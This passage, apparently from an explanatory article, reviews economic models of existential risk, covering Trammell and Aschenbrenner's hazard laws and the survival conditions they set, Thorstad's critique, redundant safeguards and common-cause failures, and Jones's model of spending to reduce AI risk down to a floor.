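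All these paths assume that the world allocates labour as a single planner would. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that safety is a global public good and that real societies probably provide too little of it. He treats the planner's path as the best that good institutions could achieve for an impatient public. In a comment on Snodin's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that this assumption removes nearly all of the problem. He says that a world that coordinated so well would have no nuclear arsenals, whereas real states, however rich, build dangerous technology because they fear falling behind rivals. Another commenter replies that neglect of future generations matters more than failures of global coordination. The model's discount rate accounts for some of that neglect, but the model does not include rivalry between states.

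### Thorstad's doubts about a time of perils

The simulated hazard rises and then falls, which would support an older idea, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity is living through a temporary "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this idea. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he objects that people have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad criticizes chiefly the hope, found in Sagan and Toby Ord, that humanity will grow wiser, which he says lacks detail. He calls Aschenbrenner's model "probably the best argument" for the time of perils, but disputes its assumptions.

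His main objection is that consumption drives the hazard in the model, while people who think existential risk is high mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. He sees no reason to expect the proofs to hold if A and B replace C and H in the hazard law. Holness-Tofts partly defends the original choice on the grounds that knowing how to build a nuclear weapon does little damage if nobody builds one. The substitution would also remove one obstacle to survival. A society could stop consumption research, hold A fixed and let safety technology grow with its population, though a planner might not choose to do so. The hazard would then fall exponentially whatever the value of ε.

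Thorstad adds that safety research can create dangers of its own. Technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, and some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose developing it for that reason. In the model, safety output only lowers the hazard. Such side effects would reduce β and could move a fragile world into the hyper-fragile region. Like Shulman, Thorstad doubts that societies will allocate resources optimally, because even the largest countries bear only a fraction of the global risk and short election cycles favour the present.

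The length of the dangerous period matters to his wider argument about the value of reducing existential risk now. With a risk of 20% per century during that period and 0.1% afterwards, he calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries, but only 2.8 if it lasts ten. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, risk peaks at a lower level but stays elevated for a very long time, so even if the Kuznets curve is correct, safety might not come soon enough for reducing risk now to have the enormous value its advocates claim.

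In a footnote to their December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe their later model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, but they give no reason there. That model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which answers his main objection. But its central case still assumes a planner who chooses policy optimally, and its safety measures can only reduce the hazard.

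## Trammell and Aschenbrenner's power law with spending chosen by a planner

In their later paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced the 2020 model with a simpler one that has no workers or scientists to allocate. Technology grows on its own, and a planner decides only how much consumption to give up for safety. The model yields exact formulas for how fast the hazard eventually falls and for when survival is possible.

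Unless another date appears, the results below come from the paper's full text of 7 December 2024. Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a new abstract on 23 December 2025, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites a 2026 version.

### The hazard when people give up consumption

As before, A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of potential consumption that people keep, so they give up 1 − x for safety. Technology is measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing, so actual consumption is

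C = A × x

The sacrifice includes bans on risky production methods as well as spending on services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if people keep the same share of potential consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is above 1, which gives safety diminishing returns: each further percentage point of consumption given up lowers the hazard by less than the one before. They adapted this law from the economist Nancy Stokey's 1998 model of pollution.

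To compare this with the earlier power law, let safety spending H be everything that people give up, A − C. The hazard is then

δ = δ̄ × C^β × (C + H)^(−(β−α))

When safety takes most of potential consumption, C + H is close to H. The hazard then follows the earlier power law, with β as the elasticity with respect to consumption and β − α as the exponent on safety spending. With no safety spending, the hazard is δ̄ × A^α, which is finite, whereas under the 2020 law it was infinite.

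As before, β must exceed α, because otherwise better technology could not make a given level of consumption safer. If technology doubles and the whole gain goes to safety, x halves, so the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(α−β). With α = 1, the hazard halves if β = 2 and rises by 41% if β = 0.5.

### What the planner weighs

The planner maximizes expected utility over all future time, discounted at a rate ρ. Utility at each date is

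u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

or ln C when γ is 1. Extinction has a utility of zero, and so does a life at C = 1, the level at which living is no better than being dead. The value of civilization's future at date t, given that it has survived so far, is

v(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−ρ(s−t)) × (S(s)/S(t)) × u(C(s)) ds

The planner weights consumption at a future time s by S(s)/S(t), the chance that people alive at t survive to s.

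Raising x by one percent raises consumption by one percent, which adds utility in proportion to C × u′(C), or C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by β percent. Since a catastrophe would destroy a future worth v, the cost is proportional to βδv. The planner raises x until the gain and the cost are equal:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

In a poor society, the gain can exceed the cost even at x = 1. The planner then gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises at αg, where g is the growth rate of technology. As people get richer, the gain from extra consumption shrinks relative to the value of the future. At some date the two sides become equal, and from then on the planner chooses

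x = (β × δ̄ × A^(α+γ−1) × v)^(−1/(β+γ−1))

Better technology and a more valuable future both lower the share that people keep.

If γ is greater than 1, utility can never exceed 1/(γ − 1), however rich people become. The value of the future therefore levels off at 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). With v constant, the planner's condition requires the hazard to fall in proportion to C^(1−γ), at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption, g_C. Since x grows at g_C − g, the hazard law gives a second expression for the same rate of change:

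αg + β(g_C − g) = −(γ − 1)g_C

Solving for consumption growth gives

g_C = g(β − α) / (β + γ − 1)

and the hazard eventually falls at the rate

g(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

An exponentially falling hazard has a finite total, so survival is possible. The discount rate doesn't appear in the formula. An impatient planner starts making sacrifices later and accepts more risk along the way, but the hazard eventually falls as fast as it would under a patient one.

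### Why the threshold is at γ = 1

When γ is at most 1, utility has no upper limit, so the value of the future keeps growing. The planner's condition then implies a different hazard path.

| Curvature of utility | Value of the future, v | Long-run growth of consumption | Long-run hazard | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ > 1 | Levels off | g(β − α)/(β + γ − 1) | Falls exponentially | Possible |
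| γ = 1 | Grows linearly with time | g(β − α)/β | Falls like ρ/((β − α)gt) | Impossible |
| γ < 1 | Grows in proportion to C^(1−γ) | g(β − α)/β | Settles at a positive constant | Impossible |

When γ is below 1, the benefit of a one percent rise in consumption and the value of the future both grow like C^(1−γ), so the planner's condition can hold only if the hazard stays constant. People give up a growing share of their potential consumption, but this only offsets the added danger from new technology. When γ is 1, the benefit of a one percent rise in consumption stays constant, while the value of the future grows like ln C. Consumption grows exponentially, so ln C grows linearly and the hazard falls like 1/t.

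If ρ = 2%, g = 2%, α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard under logarithmic utility approaches 1/t, so each doubling of elapsed time eventually halves the chance that civilization has survived. With γ = 0.5, the hazard instead settles at 0.5% a year, a rate at which civilization would last another 200 years on average.

The result requires a catastrophe that ends everything. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck study disasters equivalent to losing a fixed proportion of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that, in this setting, the fraction of consumption people would give up to avoid the disaster doesn't depend on how rich they are. Growth alone would then give them no reason to lower x.

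Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic research on saving, asset prices and labour supply to support a γ above 1, and they take 1.5 as a central estimate. That evidence comes from people at present levels of wealth, but the survival result depends on γ at levels of consumption far higher than any yet observed. If γ is only slightly above 1, the hazard declines slowly. With the other values above, it eventually falls by 0.1% a year if γ is 1.1, 0.4% if γ is 1.5 and 0.67% if γ is 2.

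### A simulated peak 25 years from now

The paper's simulation uses γ = 1.5 and the same values of ρ, g, α and β. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats year 75 as the present. As in the 2020 simulation, a year of life today is worth about four times annual consumption per person, and today's hazard is about 0.1% a year.

The hazard rises by 2% a year until about year 100, when it reaches roughly 0.18% and the planner starts giving up consumption. In the long run x falls by 1.2% a year and consumption grows by 0.8%. Technology raises the hazard by 2% a year and the decline in x lowers it by 2 × 1.2% = 2.4%, so the hazard falls by 0.4% a year. The growth condition for fixed budgets gives the same rate. Safety spending grows at 2% with an exponent of 1 and consumption grows at 0.8% with an elasticity of 2, so the hazard falls by 2% − 2 ×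 0.8% = 0.4% a year.

The probability of long-run survival from the present is about 65%, which means a cumulative hazard of 0.43. Only about 0.03 of this comes from the 25 years before the hazard peaks. The hazard then falls so slowly that more than nine-tenths of the total comes after the peak.

The corresponding probability in the 2020 simulation, which used the same γ, discount rate and present hazard, was 19.3%. The newer figure of 65% is much higher largely because the hazard starts to fall within decades instead of centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose δ̄, α and β partly to put the peak near year 100 and make the rise and fall easy to see on a graph, so the 65% is not a forecast. Their rough estimate of β from spending data is also far above 2.

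As in the 2020 model, the sacrifice eventually becomes extreme. Under these parameters, people give up half of their potential consumption about 80 years from now. Five hundred years after the peak, they keep about 0.2% of it, but they still consume nearly 50 times as much as at the peak because technology has by then multiplied potential consumption by about 22,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their simulation has an unappealing feature, which is that the hazard rises only while society makes no sacrifices for safety. Over the past century, danger and safety effort have arguably both grown. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this figure a great underestimate of the relevant sacrifice, because it leaves out consumption forgone through regulation and measures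 aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

Safety spending starts suddenly because, under the hazard law, the first unit has only a limited benefit. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner modify the law so that the first units are extremely effective. The planner then gives up some consumption from early on, and the hazard rises smoothly to a peak and falls again. The long-run rates stay the same, because the change mainly affects the hazard when x is close to 1.

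### How fast technology and consumption must grow

With γ above 1, survival is possible at any constant positive growth rate of technology. It can become impossible if growth slows down. Let technology grow as t^k, so that its growth rate at date t is k/t. Substituting this rate into the formula for the decline in hazard gives

δ ∝ t^(−k(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1))

The total is finite only if the exponent is steeper than −1, which requires

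k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

The 2024 text has α − β instead of β − α, both here and in a later proof. This sign error would make the threshold negative, so any growth would be enough.

With the simulation's parameters, the threshold is 2.5/0.5, or 5. If technology grows as t⁴, the hazard falls like t^(−0.8) and catastrophe is certain, but if it grows as t⁶, the hazard falls like t^(−1.2) and there is some chance of survival. On the borderline path, technology grows at 2% a year initially, 1% after 250 years and 0.5% after 750. Technology still improves without limit, but people get richer too slowly for their growing demand for safety to keep the total hazard finite. A higher γ lowers the threshold, which is 21 at γ = 1.1 and 3 at γ = 2.

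An appendix extends the result to a broad class of hazard laws and growth paths. It keeps γ above 1 and assumes that safety never has increasing returns and that better technology doesn't raise the hazard if consumption stays constant. Let η be the elasticity of the hazard with respect to x, which was β in the original law. The planner's condition becomes

C^(1−γ) = η × δ × v

If consumption grows without limit, the left side goes to zero. The value of the future doesn't, so the hazard must go to zero. Survival also requires the hazard to fall fast enough that its total over time is finite. If consumption grows as t^m and η stays constant, the hazard falls as t^(−m(γ−1)), and its total is finite only if m is greater than 1/(γ − 1). Consumption must therefore grow faster than t² if γ is 1.5, faster than t if γ is 2, and faster than the square root of t if γ is 3. The result for γ = 1.5 agrees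 with the threshold of k = 5, since consumption in that case grows as t^(0.4k), which is t² when k is 5.

The appendix proves that consumption growth above this threshold is enough for survival under any law in the class. Growth below it rules out survival if η has an upper limit. In the paper's variant with redundant safeguards, where the hazard falls exponentially with safety spending per unit of consumption, η rises without limit.

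This condition applies only to consumption on the planner's chosen path. Making people consume more would raise the hazard. A planner lets consumption grow faster than the threshold only if safety requires so little spending that, at the threshold, another unit of consumption would be worth more than another unit of safety.

The case α = β fails this test. The hazard law reduces to δ = δ̄ × C^α, so the hazard depends only on consumption, and better technology doesn't make a given level of consumption safer. Once consumption is high enough, the planner stops it from growing. With α and β both equal to 1 and the other simulation values unchanged, consumption stops at about 2.7 times today's level, with a hazard of about 0.3% a year forever. Faster growth cannot make long-run survival possible, because every path that keeps consumption above some positive level has an infinite total hazard.

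### Faster growth and state risk

So far the danger has been state risk, which accrues for every unit of time that civilization spends at a given level of technology. If technology keeps improving, civilization passes through each level once, and the cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)^(−1) dA

Faster growth through any range of A shortens the time spent in that range, so X falls if it is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the opposite case of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to relive the past century's nuclear standoffs and new biological hazards. If this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

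A planner strengthens this effect. Wealth makes stricter safety policy worthwhile, so growth is more likely to lead to a finite X. Expected future growth also raises v, the value of the future, so once the planner starts making sacrifices for safety, it makes larger ones at each level of technology.

In the paper's example, technology suddenly jumps forward ten years. The hazard immediately rises by 22%, and people at the time could easily conclude that the jump had made civilization less safe. But civilization skips ten years of risk, which lowers X by 0.011 and raises the survival probability by about 0.7 percentage points. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that short-term concerns can be a reason to slow technology even where doing so would not improve long-run survival.

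A permanent change in the growth rate matters much more. If growth rose from 2% to 3% today and the planner kept the same policy at each level of technology, X would fall by a third and the chance of survival would rise from 65% to 75%. The planner's response to a more valuable future could raise that chance further. With growth of 1%, the chance would be at most 42%.

When X is infinite, a temporary acceleration leaves the chance of lasting forever at zero. A permanent acceleration can make survival possible, for example by raising k from 4 to 6 in the simulation, but it can't do so when α equals β.

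Growth can still bring catastrophe closer when survival is impossible. With γ = 0.5 and the other simulation values, stopping technology at its 1949 level would leave a hazard of 0.024% a year, and the expected wait for catastrophe would be about 4,200 years. Continued growth would eventually raise the hazard to 0.5% a year, and the expected wait from then on would be 200 years. A jump in technology can also raise X if a long stagnation follows, because civilization spends the stagnation at a more dangerous level of technology.

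Greater patience lowers the hazard, as greater wealth does. In the long run of the simulation, permanently doubling technology lowers the hazard at each later date by 13%, while halving the discount rate lowers it by 43%. For these values of α and β, equal proportional changes in technology and the discount rate have equally large effects when γ is 3, and technology matters more when γ is higher.

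In the December 2025 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological development involves no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk as long as growth is below the rate that minimizes total risk. Growth could therefore still be too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business essay about that version of the paper, quotes a passage explaining how. If developing technology is itself dangerous, and the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of development, the safest growth rate can be finite. It remains above zero if there is any state risk.

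### When safety policy does not respond

Faster growth can lower state risk even if the planner's choices aren't optimal. If x depends only on the level of technology, the hazard does too, so acceleration lowers X whenever X is finite. A society could be consistently too lax about safety and still benefit from faster growth, as long as it adopts the same safety measures at each level of technology when growth speeds up.

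The result can fail if the timing of safety policy doesn't depend on the pace of technology. In the earlier example with a fixed safety path, faster technology turned a finite X into an infinite one. Real institutions may resemble this case if treaties and regulations take just as many years to develop when technology moves faster.

If society never gives up any consumption, the hazard in the simulation rises at the same rate as technology. Long-run survival is then impossible at any growth rate, but slower growth delays catastrophe. The chance of surviving the next 200 years is 7% with 2% growth and 53% with 1% growth. Even with a planner, faster growth raises the hazard until the planner starts giving up consumption, about 25 years from now at 2% growth, and reduces risk only later.

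The model also treats technology as a single sequence of inventions, and acceleration means moving through that sequence faster. Subsidizing a dangerous technology that nobody would otherwise have invented is not acceleration in this sense, and it may raise total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

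They argue that slowing technology lowers total state risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. How often this condition holds is an empirical question outside the model. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy falls far short of what even a conventional discount rate would justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not treat their result as an argument against regulating dangerous technology, since one of the main ways growth lowers risk in the model is by bringing severe regulation sooner.

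## Redundant safeguards as an exponential law

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their power law for clarity and did not derive it from any account of how safety measures work. In an appendix to the December 2024 version, they instead model safeguards that must all fail before a catastrophe happens. The hazard then falls exponentially with the number of safeguards, as it does with the number of backup copies in Sandberg and Armstrong's work.

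### From single safeguards to a hazard rate

Suppose each unit of consumption has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given period. Society also makes H units of safety goods and spreads them evenly over its C units of consumption, so each unit has H/C safeguards. Each safeguard fails with probability b̃, independently of the others. One unit of consumption then causes a catastrophe with probability p × b̃^(H/C), and the chance that at least one of the C units does so is

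1 − (1 − p × b̃^(H/C))^C

For example, let p be 0.1%, C be 100 and b̃ be 10%. The risk per period is 9.5% with no safeguards, 1% with one safeguard per unit and 0.1% with two.

People keep a fraction x of potential consumption A, so C is Ax, H is A(1 − x), and each unit has (1 − x)/x safeguards. In continuous time the hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ × A × x × e^(−b(1−x)/x)

Here δ̄ is the hazard from one unprotected unit, which the paper's main formula sets to 1, and b = −ln b̃. A safeguard that fails 10% of the time has b ≈ 2.3.

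This law is much more demanding than the earlier exponential law, e^(−bH), because its exponent contains safety spending per unit of consumption instead of total safety spending. If people always consume the same share of potential consumption, the number of safeguards per unit of consumption never changes, and the hazard grows as fast as technology. In the example, doubling both consumption and the stock of safeguards raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. Under the earlier law, spending a constant share of a growing economy on safety was always enough for survival.

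To hold the hazard steady while consumption grows at 2% a year, b × H/C has to rise by 0.02 a year. With b at 2.3, that means adding one more safeguard per unit of consumption about every 115 years. Long-run survival requires adding safeguards somewhat faster.

### The planner's path when γ is above 1

The planner's condition is the same as before, C^(1−γ) = η × δ × v, where v is the value of the future and η is the elasticity of the hazard with respect to x. Under the power law η was the constant β. With redundant safeguards it is

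η = 1 + b/x

and so it rises without limit as x falls. As under the power law, the planner gives up nothing at first and the hazard rises with technology. Once the sacrifices begin, the condition becomes

(Ax)^(1−γ) = (1 + b/x) × δ̄ × A × x × e^(−b(1−x)/x) × v

If γ is above 1, v levels off. Technology grows as e^(gt), so the logarithm of the left side falls by (γ − 1)gt, while the logarithm of the right side changes by gt − b/x. The remaining terms grow only like ln t. Setting the two equal gives b/x ≈ γgt, or

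x ≈ b/(gγt)

Safeguards therefore lower the logarithm of the hazard by γgt while growth in consumption raises it by gt, so the hazard falls at the rate g(γ − 1) in the long run. With g at 2% and γ at 1.5, it falls by 1% a year, compared with 0.4% under the power law with the simulation's α and β.

Under the exponential law, the share people keep for consumption falls only in proportion to 1/t, whereas under the power law it falls by 1.2% a year forever. Consumption growth therefore approaches the full 2% a year, against 0.8% under the power law. This explains most of the faster decline in the hazard, because under both laws the planner lets the hazard fall γ − 1 times as fast as consumption grows in the long run. Consumption grows faster with redundancy because safety requires a smaller extra sacrifice.

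Trammell and Aschenbrenner give these long-run rates but don't simulate the redundancy model. The figures here come from a rough numerical solution with b = 1 and the other values from their main simulation. With these values, the two laws give the same hazard at x = 1, and the first small sacrifice has the same effect under both. Under both laws, people give up half of their potential consumption within about 80 years from now. Five hundred years after the hazard peaks, they still consume about 7% of their potential with redundant safeguards, compared with 0.2% under the power law. Their consumption is then about 1,500 times its level at the hazard's peak, compared with nearly 50 times under the power law, and the hazard is 0.0004% a year, compared with 0.019%. The chance of long-run survival from the present is roughly 84% with redundant safeguards and 65% under the power law.

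Redundancy also makes survival possible with slower technological progress. If technology grows as t^k, the same derivation gives a hazard that falls roughly as t^(−k(γ−1)), so survival requires k to exceed 1/(γ − 1). With γ at 1.5, the threshold is 2, compared with 5 under the power law.

Thorstad's objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model applies here too, because the danger again comes from consumption. Suppose each unit of consumption becomes more dangerous as technology advances, with its unprotected hazard growing as A^j for some positive j. The planner's condition then gives b/x ≈ (γ + j)gt. People keep a smaller share for consumption, but the hazard still falls at rate g(γ − 1) in the long run, because linear growth in safeguards per unit can offset exponential growth in danger.

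### Survival with logarithmic utility

The paper states its redundancy result only for γ above 1. The results below for lower values were calculated from the planner's condition and do not appear in the paper.

When γ is 1, the left side of the condition is 1 at every date. Consumption grows at close to g, so ln C is roughly gt and the value of the future is roughly gt/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. The elasticity b/x is also roughly gt. The condition is then 1 ≈ gt × δ × gt/ρ, which gives

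δ ≈ ρ/(g²t²)

Substituting this hazard into the hazard function gives b/x equal to gt plus a term that grows like ln t, so the approximation is consistent. The integral of 1/t² over time is finite, so long-run survival is possible, whereas catastrophe was certain under the power law. With ρ and g both at 2%, the hazard is about 50/t² a year. A civilization that reaches year 1,000 faces a further cumulative hazard of about 0.05, which gives it a 95% chance of lasting forever.

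If γ is below 1, C^(1−γ) and the value of the future grow at the same rate, which kept the hazard constant under the power law. With redundancy, the rising elasticity makes the hazard fall like 1/t, but its total over time still diverges. The calculation assumes that ρ exceeds (1 − γ)g, since otherwise the value of the future would be infinite.

| Curvature of utility | Hazard under the power law | Hazard with redundant safeguards | Long-run survival |
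|---|---|---|---|
| γ > 1 | Falls at g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1), or 0.4% a year at γ = 1.5 | Falls at g(γ − 1), or 1% a year at γ = 1.5 | Possible under both |
| γ = 1 | ρ/((β − α)gt), or 1/t | ρ/(g²t²), or 50/t² | Possible only with redundancy |
| γ < 1 | Constant, 0.5% a year at γ = 0.5 | (1 − γ)(ρ − (1 − γ)g)/(gt), or 0.25/t at γ = 0.5 | Impossible under both |

At γ = 0.5, both laws lead to certain catastrophe, but at very different speeds. The chance of having survived halves about every 140 years under the power law, while with redundancy it halves each time the elapsed time grows sixteenfold.

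All three rows follow from writing the planner's condition as δ = C^(1−γ)/(ηv). Under a power law, η is constant, but with redundant safeguards it grows in proportion to time, which divides the hazard by an extra factor of t. That factor changes the outcome at γ = 1, where the power law was on the borderline, but not when γ is below 1.

The result at γ = 1 also depends on technology growing exponentially. If technology grows only as a power of time, both b/x and ln C grow like ln t, so the hazard falls like 1/(ln t)² and its total over all time is infinite, however large the power.

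### When safeguards fail together

These results require safeguards to remain independent as their number grows without limit. With γ at 1.5, b at 2.3 and the simulation's other values, the planner would want about 11 safeguards for every unit of consumption by year 1,000. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and the chance that all of them fail together would have to be below one in 100 billion.

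Reliability engineers have long doubted this kind of multiplication. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components at once. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat the purpose of redundancy. Bäckström, He and colleagues explain that these failures break the independence assumption in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to calculate how component failures combine into an accident. Once one component has failed, the others may be more likely to fail too.

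Suppose a shared cause defeats all the safeguards in 1% of cases, and otherwise each safeguard fails independently 10% of the time. With n safeguards, the chance that all fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1^n.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
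| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

The second safeguard removes most of the risk in both columns. With a common cause, layers after the third reduce the risk very little, and the chance of total failure never drops below 1%. With six layers, assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of 10,000. Someone who tested only the first two layers could conclude that the exponential law describes the risk fairly well.

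A common way to account for this is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction, beta, of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group. (This beta is unrelated to the exponent β in the power law.) Under that assumption, adding copies of the same safeguard cannot reduce the risk from the shared cause. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat report that the model has become the de facto choice because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

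Data from nuclear plants give some idea of how large the shared part can be. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, use a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, they estimate that about 1.1% of failure events in a redundant pair disable both pumps. Suppose each pump failed to start once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million attempts, but with this estimate both would fail about 20 times in a million.

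The fraction is 1.5% for failures with design causes, 1.9% for human causes and 3.5% for environmental causes. Human causes include faulty maintenance procedures, which staff may repeat on every pump, and environmental causes include debris and extreme temperatures. Some equipment is also more prone to shared failures. The starting estimates for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times the average across components, while those for pumps and generators are below average.

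In the redundancy model, if a common cause defeats every safeguard in a fraction q of potential catastrophes, the hazard can't fall below δ̄ × q × C, which grows with consumption. The planner therefore eventually stops consumption growth, as in the earlier case where α equals β. With q at 1% and the simulation's other values, consumption would level off at about 48 times today's level, with a hazard of about 0.05% a year. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, even though γ is above 1 and the number of safeguards per unit keeps growing.

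Survival would remain possible if q itself kept falling, by more than 2% a year while consumption grows at 2% a year. Engineers can reduce shared causes of failure by using different kinds of safeguards instead of more copies of one kind. Ma and colleagues note that redundant digital systems can fail together when they run software with the same function, and that regulators require designs to be diverse as well as redundant.

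Common-cause failures at US nuclear plants have become much rarer. Ma and colleagues count 164 in 1997–2001, or 33 a year, and 13 in 2017–2020, or about three a year. Complete failures, in which the shared cause disabled the whole redundant group, fell from 25 to 2 over the same periods. That is a decline of about 11% a year, much faster than the 2% in the example. But these counts could fall because components fail less often in general, even if the fraction of failures that are shared does not fall. Two complete failures in the last period are also too few to show whether the decline is continuing.

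## Jones's 2025 model of exponential decay down to a floor

A hazard floor is the part of the hazard that remains however much a society spends on safety. One source is a common cause that defeats every safeguard, because adding more safeguards cannot remove that risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) includes a floor in its hazard function without tying it to a particular cause.

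### A share of the risk that spending can remove

In Jones's model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of T years. Each of N people spends x during that period to reduce it. (In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, x was the fraction of consumption that people keep.) The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. Total spending Nx and α correspond to H and b in the earlier exponential law. The removable part of the risk decays exponentially with spending, but total risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ0.

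In the benchmark, δ0 is 1%, the period lasts ten years, and φ is 0.5. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, cutting the total from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending can bring it below 0.5%.

Without a floor, the elasticity of the hazard rises in proportion to spending. With the floor in Jones's benchmark, it peaks at about 0.28, when safety spending is about 18% of GDP for the decade, and then falls towards zero because hardly any removable risk is left.

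Jones assumes that people value only their own lives, at about $10 million each, and finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. The best share drops to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Across 10 million simulations with different parameter values, the best share averages 8.1%. In a third of the simulations the best choice is to spend nothing, because the risk is small or hard to reduce.

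These results depend on the size of the removable part of the risk, φδ0, but not on the size of the floor, (1 − φ)δ0. An extra unit of spending lowers the risk by αφδ0 × e^(−αNx), which doesn't include the floor. Jones finds that a 0.5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP if half of the risk is removable. A 1% risk would justify the same share if only a quarter of it were removable, although the floor would be three times as high.

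### If the same risk came back every decade

In Jones's model, the risk occurs once, so a civilization that survives the decade is safe from it. Gan's model of an AI takeoff also has a set period of danger, with no hazard after the takeoff is complete. If the danger ends, a floor on the risk lowers the chance of survival but leaves it positive. In Jones's benchmark, the chance of survival is at least 99% even with no safety spending.

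Suppose instead that the same hazard returned every decade. The table shows what different levels of spending would achieve if society kept them up forever.

| Safety spending, share of GDP | Risk per decade | Time for the chance of survival to halve | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 690 years | 0.004% |
| 15.8% | 0.67% | 1,040 years | 0.12% |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 1,380 years | 0.7% |

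Even unlimited spending would only double the half-life, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero in every row.

This doesn't undermine Jones's conclusion about spending, because the risk in his model ends after the decade and he counts only benefits to people alive now. A typical person in the model has about 30 years left to live after the decade. A later risk of 0.5% per decade would reduce the value of those years by less than 2%, so the case for spending now would be almost as strong.

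### Why the floor matters more than the decay law

Hazards from separate sources add up, so the chances of surviving each of them multiply. If f is a constant floor, measured per year, the chance of surviving to year t is

S(t) = e^(−ft) × (the chance of surviving the removable part)

The decay law affects only the second factor. The first goes to zero under any law and any budget.

In this example, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, which is close to Jones's 1% per decade. Safety spending grows at 2% a year, and risk-generating activity doesn't grow. β is 0.5 under the power law, and b times today's spending is 0.5 under the exponential law, so a small increase in spending has the same effect today under both. In the last two columns, half of the starting hazard is a floor that spending can't reduce.

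| Chance of surviving | Power law, no floor | Exponential law, no floor | Power law, 0.05% floor | Exponential law, 0.05% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 90% | 95% | 58% | 59% |
| 10,000 years | 90% | 95% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Forever | 90% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

In the first few centuries, the choice between the exponential and power laws can affect survival more than the floor does. In an earlier example, where risk-generating activity grew at 2% a year, the chance of surviving 200 years was 84% under the exponential law and 18% under the power law. A floor of 0.05% a year would reduce either figure by about a tenth. Over the long run, though, the decay law affects survival only if the floor is zero or falls towards zero.

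Growing wealth doesn't lower the floor either. Suppose Jones's hazard recurs, consumption grows at 2% a year, and people keep weighing safety against consumption as they do in his model. His curvature of utility, γ, is 2, so the value of an extra unit of consumption falls by about 4% a year. People therefore spend enough on safety to cut the removable risk by about 4% a year too. Starting from the 0.17% that remains in the first decade, the removable risk adds up to roughly 0.5% over all time, which is about as much as the floor adds every decade.

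A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, criticizes a time-of-perils model for assuming that yearly risk never drops below 1 in 10,000. With that floor, the chance of surviving another million years after the dangerous period is about 10^(−43). The comment objects that this amounts to assuming no technologically advanced civilization can last long.

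Uncertainty about the floor makes such extreme figures less plausible. In his simulations, Jones draws φ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If δ0 is 1% per decade and the hazard recurs, averaging over φ gives a 10% chance of surviving 10,000 years with unlimited spending, compared with 0.7% when φ is known to be 0.5. The average is higher because some possible floors are close to zero. It still falls towards zero, roughly as 1/t, because φ has no chance of being exactly 1. If there were a 10% chance that the floor was exactly zero, the chance of surviving forever could be as high as 10%.

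### How a floor could fall

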